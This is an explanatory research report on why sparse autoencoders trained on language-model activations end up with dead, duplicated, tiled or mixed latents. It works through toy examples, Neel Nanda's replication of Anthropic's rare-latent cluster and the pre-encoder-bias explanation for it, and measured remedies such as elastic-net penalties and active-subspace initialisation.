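# Feature collapse in sparse autoencoders, and whether normalisation and tied decoder weights prevent it

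## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it mean for its features to collapse?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes in one vector from the larger model and reconstructs it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script. But after training, many of the directions are often unused, duplicated or without a clear meaning, and researchers use the word "collapse" for several of these outcomes.

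The vectors come from inside the language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Many SAEs use the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, while others use the neurons inside a layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has 512 dimensions.

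Such a vector is hard to interpret one coordinate at a time, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic describe a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature has to overlap with others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that this overlap is tolerable only when few features are active at once.

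If that is right, researchers need more than 512 directions to describe a layer of 512 neurons. A list with more directions than dimensions is called overcomplete. Bricken and colleagues tried between 512 and 131,072 directions on a layer of this size. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used up to 16 million on activations from GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

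A latent is one hidden unit of the SAE, while a feature is something that the language model itself represents. A latent may or may not capture a feature. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses the terms this way because many papers call both things "features". Collapse is hard to describe without this distinction, because collapse is a mismatch between the number of latents and the number of features they capture.

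### The equations

Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let the SAE have m latents, with m larger than n. The encoder computes the latents' activations f, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation x̂ of the input:

f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The SAE first subtracts a learned vector b_dec, which approximates a typical activation. Each latent has an encoder vector, one row of W_enc, and the dot product of that row with the centred input measures how far the input points in the latent's direction. The bias b_enc raises or lowers each latent's threshold for activating. The activation function σ then sets most of the results to zero, leaving f, a list of m numbers of which only a few are positive. The decoder multiplies each positive number by its latent's decoder vector, one column of W_dec, then sums the results and adds b_dec back.

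Training minimises the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between input and output. Minimising this loss alone would not make the latents sparse, because with more latents than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same vector. Training must therefore also force most latents to stay at zero.

One option is an L1 penalty. Here σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss becomes

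L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

so that every unit of activation costs λ. A larger λ gives a sparser f and a worse reconstruction. The penalty also has a side effect, since it pushes down the activations that ought to be there along with those that ought not.

The other option is TopK, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models. It keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty and the experimenter chooses the sparsity directly. TopK keeps the same number of activations for simple and complicated tokens. To let that number vary, a variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, keeping an average of k per token.

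Two numbers summarise the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and E is an average over tokens; the subtracted ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, class both sparsity and reconstruction as structural metrics, meaning that they check whether the SAE does what its loss function asks of it. That is a weaker thing than finding features. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case: an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely over the whole space, and it would have no structure worth studying. FVE also weights each direction by its variance. If one direction carries 99% of the variance, an SAE that rebuilds that direction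 and nothing else scores 0.99.

### Three latents in a plane

As an example, suppose a language model has two-dimensional activations and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart: g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and g₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Exactly one feature is on for each token, with strength 2, and all three are equally common. The SAE has three latents, each using a different one of these directions as both its encoder and decoder vector, and all biases are zero.

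When the first feature is on, x = (2, 0). The three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, leaving f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs x exactly. The other two features work the same way by symmetry. So L0 is 1, FVE is 1, and the autoencoder recovers all three features from two dimensions.

It works because only one feature is on at a time. If g₁ and g₂ are both on at strength 2, the dot products are 1, 1 and −2. Interference between the two features halves both of their latents, and the output is half as long as it should be.

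In this example, the L1 penalty also shrinks the feature's activation. With λ = 0.2 and only the first feature on, the loss is (2 − f₁)² + 0.2f₁, which is smallest at f₁ = 1.9 rather than the true value of 2. TopK with k = 1 keeps f₁ at 2.

### Four outcomes under one name

"Feature collapse" has no agreed definition for SAEs. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (2026) uses "collapse" for units that never activate and "redundancy" for duplicates. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses "collapse" for a training run whose reconstruction fails altogether. The meaning of "dead" also varies. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies it to runs in which a small set of latents fires on every example and the rest of the dictionary is unused. Outside the SAE literature, Laurent, von Brecht and Bresson (2023), in *Feature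 Collapse*, use the term to mean that inputs with similar roles in a task receive similar representations, which they regard as good.

In this report, feature collapse means that an SAE captures far fewer distinct features than it has latents. This can happen because some latents are dead, several latents share a direction, several latents jointly reconstruct one signal, or single latents mix concepts. These causes require different measurements, and fixing one may not fix the others.

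A **dead latent** never fires. In the plane example, the third latent is dead if its bias is −3, because its largest dot product is 2. The other two latents don't respond to g₃ either, so the SAE outputs zero whenever that feature is on, and FVE drops to two thirds.

To find dead latents, one runs the SAE over a large body of text, computes the share of tokens on which each latent is nonzero, and plots these shares as a firing-frequency histogram on a logarithmic scale. Counting the latents that never fired is not enough, because the count depends on how much text one uses. In one run by Bricken and colleagues, the histogram had two humps, around 10⁻⁵ and around 10⁻⁷. By their informal reading, almost all the latents in the more frequent hump were interpretable and almost none in the rarer one, which they named the ultralow density cluster. The latents in that cluster do fire, but so rarely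 that they are dead for practical purposes.

A fixed cut-off can count interpretable latents as dead or miss latents that almost never fire. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives a firing rate of 0.01% as an example and says the threshold should suit the setting. A threshold of 0.01% (10⁻⁴) would also count the interpretable latents clustered around 10⁻⁵ as dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. A latent with a firing rate of 10⁻⁷ fires once in that many tokens on average, so if its firings are independent, about 63% of the time it would not be counted as dead.

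By any of these rules, a large share of latents can be dead. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead without countermeasures. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with the same architecture and settings had almost no dead latents on the language model GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. With 70% dead, a dictionary of 32,000 latents can hold at most 9,600 concepts. A low dead share is less informative than a high one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the dead share measures how much of the dictionary is in use, not whether the live latents match anything in the model.

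**Latents that share a direction.** If we turn the third latent onto g₂, making it a copy of the second, and halve both encoder vectors, each fires at 1 when g₂ is on and the output is still exact. The L1 penalty is also unchanged, since 1 + 1 = 2. The toy SAE no longer represents g₃, but in a wide dictionary some other latent might well cover it, and then neither part of the loss would be higher because of the duplication.

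Pairwise cosine similarity shows whether latents have collapsed onto the same direction. The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Random directions in 512 dimensions have cosines of about 0.04 in magnitude, so a cosine of 0.9 is not due to chance. Encoder and decoder vectors have to be compared separately, because a latent detects a pattern with its encoder vector and writes to the reconstruction with its decoder vector. The results can differ greatly. In a case from 2023 that Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) discusses, very rarely active latents had nearly identical encoder vectors, but their decoder vectors looked random.

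Nor does a shared decoder vector prove that two latents do the same job. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, or a decoder cosine of 0 and always fire in proportion, in both cases with perfect reconstruction. The first happens when several latents write the same direction but divide the inputs among themselves. To catch the difference they compare firing patterns as well, with a similarity that runs from 0 to 1:

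ρ = E[f_j f_k] / √(E[f_j²] E[f_k²])

Two latents with a high decoder cosine and a high ρ are duplicates in a strong sense. If only the cosine is high, they may be specialists, and whether they are wasteful depends on whether anyone needs the specialisation.

**Several latents can rebuild one signal** without resembling each other. Take two latents that point 60 degrees to either side of g₁, at (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), and let each fire at 2. Their vertical parts cancel and the sum is (2, 0), which is exactly g₁ at strength 2. The cosine between the two latents is −0.5, and each has a cosine of only 0.5 with g₁. An L1 penalty would discourage this solution because the activations add up to 4 instead of 2, but TopK with k = 2 would not.

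Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in all ten language models they examined, between 38 and 106 latents per SAE, about 1% of the live ones, jointly rebuilt a single very strong direction. They call these latents tiles. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found another form, in which latents that fire on a large share of tokens tend to come in pairs with opposite decoder vectors that together rebuild particular directions of the residual stream. A search for decoder vectors with cosine similarity near +1 would miss both forms.

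Researchers can find tiles by comparing every decoder vector with the suspected signal, then training again from another random start. Delisle and Tan count a latent as recurring if some decoder vector in the other run has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. Tiles hardly ever recur, because many different sets of them would work equally well. A group of tiles is not necessarily a failure, though. A feature may occupy several dimensions instead of one line, so assigning it more than one latent can be correct. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) accordingly treats training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature.

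A single latent can mix two concepts. For example, a latent that points halfway between g₁ and g₂, at (0.5, 0.87), fires at 1 when either feature is on. It writes the same vector both times, so its output doesn't distinguish the two features. The squared error is 3 out of a possible 4. *Feature Hedging* finds this kind of mixing in real SAEs that are too narrow for their data, where a latent merges features that tend to occur together. Absorption, a term from *A is for Absorption*, also makes it less clear what a latent represents, because a general latent doesn't fire on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

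The mixed latent has the same direction as one of the pair that rebuilt g₁ above, so we cannot identify its fault from its direction alone. We have to know the true features, which we do in toy data because the experimenter chose them. We can then compute the cosine between every true feature and every decoder vector. A feature with no cosine near 1 is missing, and a feature with two such cosines has duplicates. A latent with middling cosines to several features may be a mixture, which we can confirm from its firing pattern. Bricken and colleagues describe toy models of this kind as crucial to their early progress.

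Real language models have no such answer key. Gao and colleagues instead used 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, and looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer to each. They concede that this method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

### What "normalisation" and "tying" can mean

The two families of remedy have the same trouble with names. "Normalisation" can refer to any of these operations:

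- subtracting one vector, the same for every token, from the activations (the pre-encoder bias, b_dec in the equations above);
- subtracting from each activation vector the mean of its own entries;
- dividing each activation vector by its own length;
- multiplying all activations by one constant, to give them a standard average size;
- whitening, which rescales the data until every direction has the same variance;
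- holding each decoder vector at length one (a unit-norm decoder);
- dividing the reported error by the error of always predicting the mean, which changes the score and leaves the SAE as it was.

SAEs often combine several forms of normalisation. For example, the SAE in *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a study of robot-control models, subtracts a learned bias, removes each sample's mean, scales the result to length one and has a unit-norm decoder.

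"Tying" is no more uniform:

- keeping the decoder matrix equal to the transpose of the encoder matrix throughout training (tied weights), as Cunningham and colleagues do;
- starting the two matrices as transposes and then letting them differ (tied initialisation), as Gao and colleagues do;
- adding a penalty that pulls each latent's encoder and decoder vectors towards each other;
- using one bias vector both for the subtraction at the input and for the addition at the output, which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) calls a "tied pre-encoder bias";
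- restricting each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to the same few neurons while their values stay free, the "tied supports" of *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026);
- sharing one set of latents between several layers or models, as in the SAE variants known as crosscoders.

An SAE can be tied in one sense and untied in another. The SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* has tied biases and a unit-norm decoder, but its encoder and decoder weights are deliberately untied.

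## Why did most features of an early autoencoder share one encoder direction?

Bricken and colleagues did not know what caused their ultralow density cluster, but they suspected it was a product of training and not a real property of the language model. They noticed that more of its latents died when training ran longer. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher they invited to comment on the paper, had trained his own SAEs on a different small model. His write-up, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023), describes an unusually clear case of latents collapsing onto one direction.

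### The replication

Nanda trained an SAE on the activations of the 2,048 neurons in gelu-1l, an open one-layer language model. The SAE had 16,384 latents and an L1 penalty, and was trained on 2 billion tokens. It was decent by the usual standards. Replacing the real activations with the SAE's output kept 92% of the layer's predictive benefit, while replacing them with their average kept only 25%. Of the eight ordinary latents he looked at, six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines in title case.

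But the ordinary latents were a minority. About 9,800 latents, or 60% of the dictionary, fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000 and formed a separate hump in the firing-frequency histogram. Removing them lowered the 92% to 91%. This is weak evidence that they were useless, because a latent that fires so rarely adds little to an average even if it represents something real.

Nanda averaged the encoder vectors of the rare latents and found that 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that average, far higher than chance would produce.

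Latents with the same encoder vector respond to the same inputs. If their biases differ, the one with the lower threshold fires wherever the other does and on some other tokens too. Nanda found one input on which 95% of the rare latents (about 9,300) fired together. If they had fired independently at their usual rates, an average of fewer than one would have fired per token.

The features' decoder vectors, however, pointed in many different directions, and no single direction accounted for much of the variation between them. One reader of the post found this odd. If latents fire on the same inputs, their outputs add up, so a single latent with one output vector could replace them all.

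Nanda then trained a second SAE from another random start. It also had a rare cluster, and the average encoder vectors of the two clusters had a cosine of 0.96. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the language model, but he could not work out what. The texts that activated it most had no obvious theme, and edits that seemed to preserve the meaning reduced the activation. The direction was not concentrated in a few neurons, did not match the average activation or the main axes along which activations vary, and was unrelated to unusually long activation vectors.

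He also tried to remove the shared direction by training a new SAE and keeping its weights perpendicular to that direction at every step. The new SAE still formed a rare cluster of similar latents, but around a different direction.

### Resets and a bug

Nanda's training method may partly explain this. The main SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* had eight latents per neuron, as his did, but by his count only 7% of its latents were in the rare cluster and another 4% were dead. He suspected that the difference came from a shortcut he took when reviving unused latents. Bricken and colleagues pointed each dead latent at an input that the SAE reconstructed badly. Every 120 million tokens, Nanda instead gave new random weights to all latents that fired on fewer than 1 token in 100,000.

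*My best guess at the important tricks for training 1L SAEs* (2023) gives his suspicion some support. In tests on the same language model with SAEs of about 131,000 latents, plain random resets preserved much less of the model's performance than a version of Anthropic's method did. The post compares performance and sparsity but does not measure the rare cluster.

Any latent that Nanda reset restarted in a random direction, so it must have turned towards the shared direction afterwards. At around 1.6 billion training tokens, the rare latents began to fire more often and passed his cut-off for resetting, so his code stopped resetting them. By the end of training, most of them fired on between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 10,000 tokens, and their frequency was still rising.

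Nanda also reported a bug in his code, which was meant to keep each decoder vector at length one, as in the original paper. It removed the part of each gradient parallel to the vector but never reset the vector's length. A step at right angles to a vector makes it slightly longer, so the lengths drifted, and he warned that this may have affected his other results. The cosines do not depend on length. The bug could have changed how the SAE trained, but it is not needed to explain why a rare cluster exists, because Anthropic's SAEs had one too.

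### A boundary that the data rarely crosses

A reader commenting on Nanda's post proposed that the rare latents were still dying when training stopped. Training changes a latent's encoder vector only on tokens where the latent fires, so the vector changes more slowly as the latent fires less often. A training run can easily end before the latent stops firing altogether.

Suppose the SAE has no use for a latent. The L1 penalty charges for every activation, so the cheapest encoder vector is the one that makes the latent fire as little as possible. For a given bias b, that is the w which minimises

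E[ReLU(w·x + b)]

The latent fires only for inputs on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, a flat boundary through activation space. Minimising the expression turns this boundary until almost all the data lies on the other side. If one orientation does this best, all useless latents will drift towards it wherever they start.

This would explain why Nanda could not interpret the direction. The objective doesn't favour any kind of text, so the few inputs that still cross the boundary may have nothing in common. It would also explain why his fix failed. There may be several orientations that leave nearly all the data on one side, and when Nanda ruled out one, the useless latents moved to another. He found the argument persuasive.

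The reader also had some evidence for the hypothesis. In one of Anthropic's plots, the dot product between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors is close to 1 for the frequent latents, which suggests that they write back roughly what they detect. For the rare latents, it is spread evenly around zero. Nanda's SAE had the same pattern, but its rare latents did not have the large negative biases seen in Anthropic's plot, which one would expect if the latents were being switched off. Under the hypothesis, rare latents should also keep getting rarer, but Nanda's became more frequent over the last 400 million tokens. The hypothesis therefore does not explain the end of his run, at least in this simple form.

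### A bias made of weights

In February 2024 Anthropic published its own short account, reporting that almost all of the rare latents' encoder weights were on a small number of neurons that are weakly active over the whole dataset. Ordinary latents had similar weights on those neurons, but they also had large weights on other neurons, where the rare latents had almost none. A rare latent therefore looked like an ordinary one without its distinctive weights.

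Anthropic's explanation for why a latent puts weight on neurons that do so little involves the pre-encoder bias, b_dec, a vector that the SAE subtracts from its input. If a neuron's activation is close to zero on nearly every token, the encoder receives nearly the same value each time, namely minus that neuron's entry in b_dec. The entry can be nonzero because b_dec is also the output bias, so if the live latents add a little to that neuron on an average token, b_dec has to subtract it. The latent's weight on that neuron then multiplies a nearly constant input, so it acts as a second bias.

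We can see from the gradients why every dying latent would acquire the same one. Take a latent with encoder vector w, bias b and decoder vector d, so that its activation is

f = ReLU(w·(x − b_dec) + b)

When the latent fires, the loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m) changes with f at the rate

g = λ − 2d·(x − x̂)

The second term measures how much more of d would help with the remaining error. For a useful latent that is firing too weakly, this term outweighs λ, so g is negative and training strengthens the activation. For a latent whose decoder vector helps with nothing, the term averages about zero. Then g is roughly λ, and training reduces the activation every time the latent fires. With learning rate η, one step of gradient descent is

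b → b − ηg

w → w − ηg(x − b_dec)

so the change in the encoder vector is proportional to the centred input x − b_dec. On tokens where the latent is silent, neither changes.

Each weakly active neuron's entry in x − b_dec is the same on every token, so every step moves a dying latent's encoder weight for that neuron in the same direction, opposite in sign to the entry, and the steps add up. These constant entries depend on the language model and b_dec, which all latents share, and not on a latent's own decoder vector or starting weights. All dying latents therefore receive the same push on these neurons.

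The other neurons vary from token to token. A latent tends to fire when their values agree with its weights, so subtracting a multiple of those values shrinks the weights towards zero. These neurons also work poorly as a negative bias, since on some tokens they would raise the latent's input instead of lowering it. After enough steps, most of the remaining weight is on the weak neurons.

Suppose there are 50 weak neurons, each with a constant input of 0.1, and a dying latent has given each a weight of −0.2. Together they contribute

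50 × 0.1 × (−0.2) = −1.0

which has the same effect as lowering the latent's bias by 1. These 50 weights have a combined length of 0.2 × √50, or about 1.41. Even if the latent still has random weights of combined length 0.4 on the other neurons, its cosine with the average of many such latents is about 0.96. That is already above the 0.95 that Nanda used.

The optimiser affects how much of the bias ends up in the weights. In plain gradient descent, each of these weights moves only a tenth as far as b does, because the constant input is 0.1. By the time the weights have gone from zero to −0.2 and contribute −1.0, b has fallen by 2. But Bricken and colleagues used Adam, which divides each parameter's steps by the typical size of that parameter's own gradients. This cancels the factor of 0.1, so the weights move about as fast as b, and b has fallen by only 0.2 when the weights contribute −1.0.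 This may be why the rare latents in Nanda's SAE did not have unusually negative biases. Most of the negative bias could have been in their encoder weights, where a plot of b would not show it.

### How well the account fits

The two explanations are compatible. If g is always λ, the updates above are gradient descent on the reader's objective, with x − b_dec in place of x. Anthropic's explanation adds a reason for the boundary to have one particular orientation.

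That reason also explains the main puzzle in Nanda's results, which was why SAEs with different random starts learned the same direction. If the direction comes from the constant inputs, it depends on which neurons of the language model are weakly active, and these are the same for every SAE trained on that model. The SAEs would therefore find the same direction even if it represented no concept. Nanda thought that a direction shared across random starts could not just be an artefact of training, but this recurrence is not enough to show that a latent captures a feature.

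The scattered decoder vectors also make sense. The gradient on a decoder vector is −2f(x − x̂), which is zero when the latent is inactive and small when it barely fires. Its direction depends on the token's reconstruction error, and the L1 penalty contributes nothing to it. So nothing pushes the decoder vectors of dying latents towards one another, and they may hardly move from their initial values.

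The shared direction did not resemble the average activation, which is also unsurprising. Strongly active neurons dominate that average, and weakly active ones contribute almost nothing.

Real constants will differ, which makes the failed fix easier to explain, because if they were all equal, forbidding the shared direction would remove the whole effect. Suppose that 25 of the neurons have a constant input of 0.05 and the other 25 have 0.15, and that Nanda's constraint rules out giving all 50 the same weight. A latent can put +0.2 on the first group and −0.2 on the second, which is perpendicular to the forbidden direction, for a total of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. It still has a hidden negative bias, along a new direction that other dying latents can also reach.

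Nanda's finding that the direction was not sparse over neurons fits less well, since Anthropic describes a small number of neurons. Perhaps even a small share of 2,048 neurons is too many to look sparse. Nanda's language model also used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose output can be slightly negative, whereas Anthropic's original model used ReLU.

Anthropic observed where the weights lie, but only hypothesised that these latents had never found a useful decoder direction and that negative gradients had then pushed their other weights towards zero. It reported confirming some implications of the account on larger models but gave no figures, and it asked readers to treat the whole update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The hidden bias is an inference from the form of the encoder. A direct test would remove the pre-encoder bias and change nothing else. In a ReLU model,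 where a weakly active neuron sits near zero, useless latents should then still die but no longer share one encoder direction.

In April 2024 Anthropic described a new training recipe that dropped the pre-encoder bias, so the encoder takes the activations as input without first subtracting b_dec. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, whereas very wide SAEs trained with the old recipe often had many dead or nearly identical latents. But the new recipe also changed the sparsity penalty, the starting weights and the learning-rate schedule, so we can't tell how much removing the bias contributed to the improvement.

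There is better evidence for the general idea that a constant input can decide a latent's fate. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* splits the number that enters a latent's activation function into two parts, where μ is the average activation:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every token, and if it is negative enough, no token can make the latent fire. In that paper, this constant part exists before training, because random encoder vectors happen to point with or against a large average, whereas in Anthropic's account training builds it up. The later result therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it produced Nanda's cluster.

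Nanda's own follow-up weakly supports the same conclusion. On a two-layer model, he found truly dead latents but few ultra-rare ones. He had trained this SAE on the layer's output, where individual neurons are no longer separate coordinates, so a latent would have no weakly active neurons to use. But he had also changed the language model, which could also explain the difference.

### Useless latents, not merged ones

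Nanda's findings suggest that the cosine of 0.95 did not come from thousands of useful features merging into one. If they had merged, we would expect the shared direction to respond to something recognisable, or to a mixture of recognisable things, and removing those latents to do noticeable damage. We would also expect their decoder vectors to be related to what they detect. Nanda found none of this. The reader allowed that the rare latents might be useful collectively, in a way quite unlike the ordinary ones, but nobody in the exchange found evidence of such a use.

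Anthropic concluded that the cluster was another case of the L1 penalty killing latents before they learn a useful direction. This report therefore counts it as a form of latent death, even though a similarity check on the encoder would show duplication. The autoencoder loses capacity as a result, and of the eight latents per neuron that Nanda trained, only about three worked.

A penalty that pushes encoder vectors apart would lower their cosine similarities without giving the latents anything to represent, which is roughly what happened when Nanda prevented the latents from using the shared direction. The latents needed useful decoder directions before the sparsity penalty stopped them from activating.

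## Why does ordinary training leave features dead, duplicated or mixed?

The L1 penalty can explain the dead latents in those early SAEs, but SAEs without one have dead latents too. A latent gets no gradient on tokens where it is inactive, and under TopK it can stay inactive just because other latents had a slightly better initialisation.

### How a latent loses its gradient

This example uses the same three features in the plane, now with TopK at k = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and all biases held at zero. Each latent's encoder and decoder start as the same vector: (0.8, 0.6) for latent 1, g₂ for latent 2, and (0.6, 0.8) for latent 3.

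1. On the first token g₁ is on, so x = (2, 0) and the dot products are 1.6, −1 and 1.2. TopK keeps only the 1.6, and the output is (1.28, 0.96). Gradient descent turns latent 1's decoder vector towards g₁, to about (1.03, 0.29). Latent 3 was nearly as close but gets no gradient.
2. On the second token g₃ is on. All three dot products are negative, so no latent fires and the output is zero. The squared error is 4, the whole squared length of the input, yet no latent's weights change.
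3. On the third token g₁ is on again. Latent 1 fires at 1.6, and this time its encoder vector moves too, to about (0.89, 0.6). On the next such token it will reach 1.78, while latent 3 will still be at 1.2.

Latent 3 doesn't fire for g₂ either, because its dot product there is 0.79 and latent 2's is 2. So the SAE has a spare latent and a missing feature, but no gradient that would train the latent to represent that feature.

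In a real SAE, a silent latent has more chances to become active, because the inputs are more varied, k is larger, and changes to the live latents or to b_dec can bring it back into the top k without any change to its own weights. Many training recipes also add an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a gradient. The basic problem is still that training improves only the latents already in use.

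### Decoder vectors that overlap

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the encoder also faces a task that is too hard for it. If we fix the decoder matrix D, each input x has an ideal sparse code, the list of activations h that minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + … + |h_m|)

Statisticians call this problem the LASSO and usually solve it in many small steps. An SAE encoder has to approximate the answer with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU.

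Under an L1 penalty, the ideal code is a different linear function of x in each of many flat-sided regions (polyhedra) of the input space, with a different set of latents active in each. How sharply the code can change with the input depends on a quantity called the Hoffman constant, which grows roughly as

H ∼ ‖D_offᵀ D_on‖ / λ_min(D_onᵀ D_on)

where D_on contains the decoder vectors of the active latents and D_off those of the inactive ones. The numerator measures the overlap between the two groups. The denominator is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products among the active vectors, and it is small when some of them are nearly parallel.

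If two active latents have unit decoder vectors with cosine c, the Gram matrix of those vectors has an eigenvalue of 1 − c. When the vectors are perpendicular, moving the input by 0.1 in the direction from one to the other changes each ideal activation by 0.07, one up and the other down. When their cosine is 0.99, the same movement changes each by 0.7. A one-layer encoder approximates such large changes badly. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, training then leaves some latents with pre-activations below zero on every input, where ReLU passes no gradient, which they call feature starvation.

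Their cleanest test uses synthetic data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, where each feature direction mixes a random vector with one vector shared by all features. TopK had few dead latents without the shared vector, but 97.7% were dead at an L0 of 16 when it made up most of each direction. This supports the link between overlap and dead latents, but the shared vector may also kill latents by giving the data a large mean. If the synthetic features have positive strengths, as SAE activations do, every input contains a large amount of the shared vector. The resulting mean can kill latents by itself, through the constant term w·μ.

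Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net SAE, uses the loss

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁f₁ + … + w_m f_m) + λ₂(f₁² + … + f_m²)

The weight wᵢ depends on a running average of latent i's activation. It reduces the L1 penalty to as little as 0.01 of its ordinary size for latents that are often strongly active, and raises it to as much as ten times its ordinary size for rarely active ones. Latents that are slow to become active would die under the higher penalty, so all weights stay at 1 for an initial period. The squared term keeps the optimisation problem stable when decoder vectors are almost parallel.

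| Data | L0 (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | FVE, TopK | FVE, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, high overlap | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

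On Llama at an L0 of 128, the remedy raises the number of live latents from about 26,000 to about 80,000 but makes reconstruction of the activations much worse. Chaudhry and colleagues describe this as a different point on a trade-off. They could be right if the extra latents capture rare features that contribute little to the variance, but they did not test whether the latents were interpretable.

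It is also unclear why the remedy works. The paper says the adaptive weights penalise highly active latents more, but under its formula they penalise them less. On Llama, λ₂ was only 0.0001, which would raise the eigenvalue in the example above from 0.01 to 0.0102. The squared term therefore stabilises only pairs of latents that are very nearly identical.

None of these SAEs had an auxiliary loss, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about SAEs that do. But two kinds of normalisation did not prevent starvation in the language-model runs, where the experimenters scaled each activation vector to length one and reset the decoder vectors' lengths after every step.

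### Inputs that fill only part of the space

An attention block, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, adds its output to the residual stream, and so does an MLP, the block of neurons that follows it. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, compared how many dimensions these vectors effectively use. They centred the activations and found their singular values σₖ, which are proportional to the spread of the data along each of its main axes. The effective rank is

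erank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one accounts for 97% of the total and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank of the attention output was about 2,500 out of 4,096. Keeping only the top 39% of directions in that layer's attention output preserved 99% of the attention block's contribution to the model's predictions. The exceptions were Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-8B on computer code, where the residual stream had a lower effective rank than the attention output.

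Llama SAEs trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, 80% died on layer 15's attention output and 70% on layer 23's. But rank cannot be the only cause, because 46% died on the residual stream at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, even though the effective ranks were almost equal (3,611 and 3,634). Sparsity also had a large effect, as raising L0 to 128 cut the dead share on layer 15's attention output from 80% to 26%.

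Wang and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, but the three-step example suggests one possibility. A random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has only about 19% of its squared length in the 768 dimensions where the data varies most, so its projection there has a length of about 0.43. Training rotates latents that fire towards this subspace, which can more than double their dot products with the data. Silent latents keep their original directions, so the gap between their dot products and those of the active latents grows.

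The proposed remedy, active-subspace initialisation, starts every latent inside the subspace. It replaces each random decoder vector d with VVᵀd, where the columns of V are the 768 main directions, and copies the result to the encoder. With 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4. An auxiliary loss left 55 dead latents and had a slightly higher reconstruction error. Starting in a random subspace of the same size gave worse results, so the choice of directions matters, not just their number.

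The method hardly helped on the residual stream of layer 15, and 5,308 latents still died on the attention output of layer 7, where the effective rank is lower. With about a million latents, it left more of them dead than the auxiliary loss did. Wang and colleagues also had to change the optimiser to reduce the share of dead latents at that size from 87% to below 1%.

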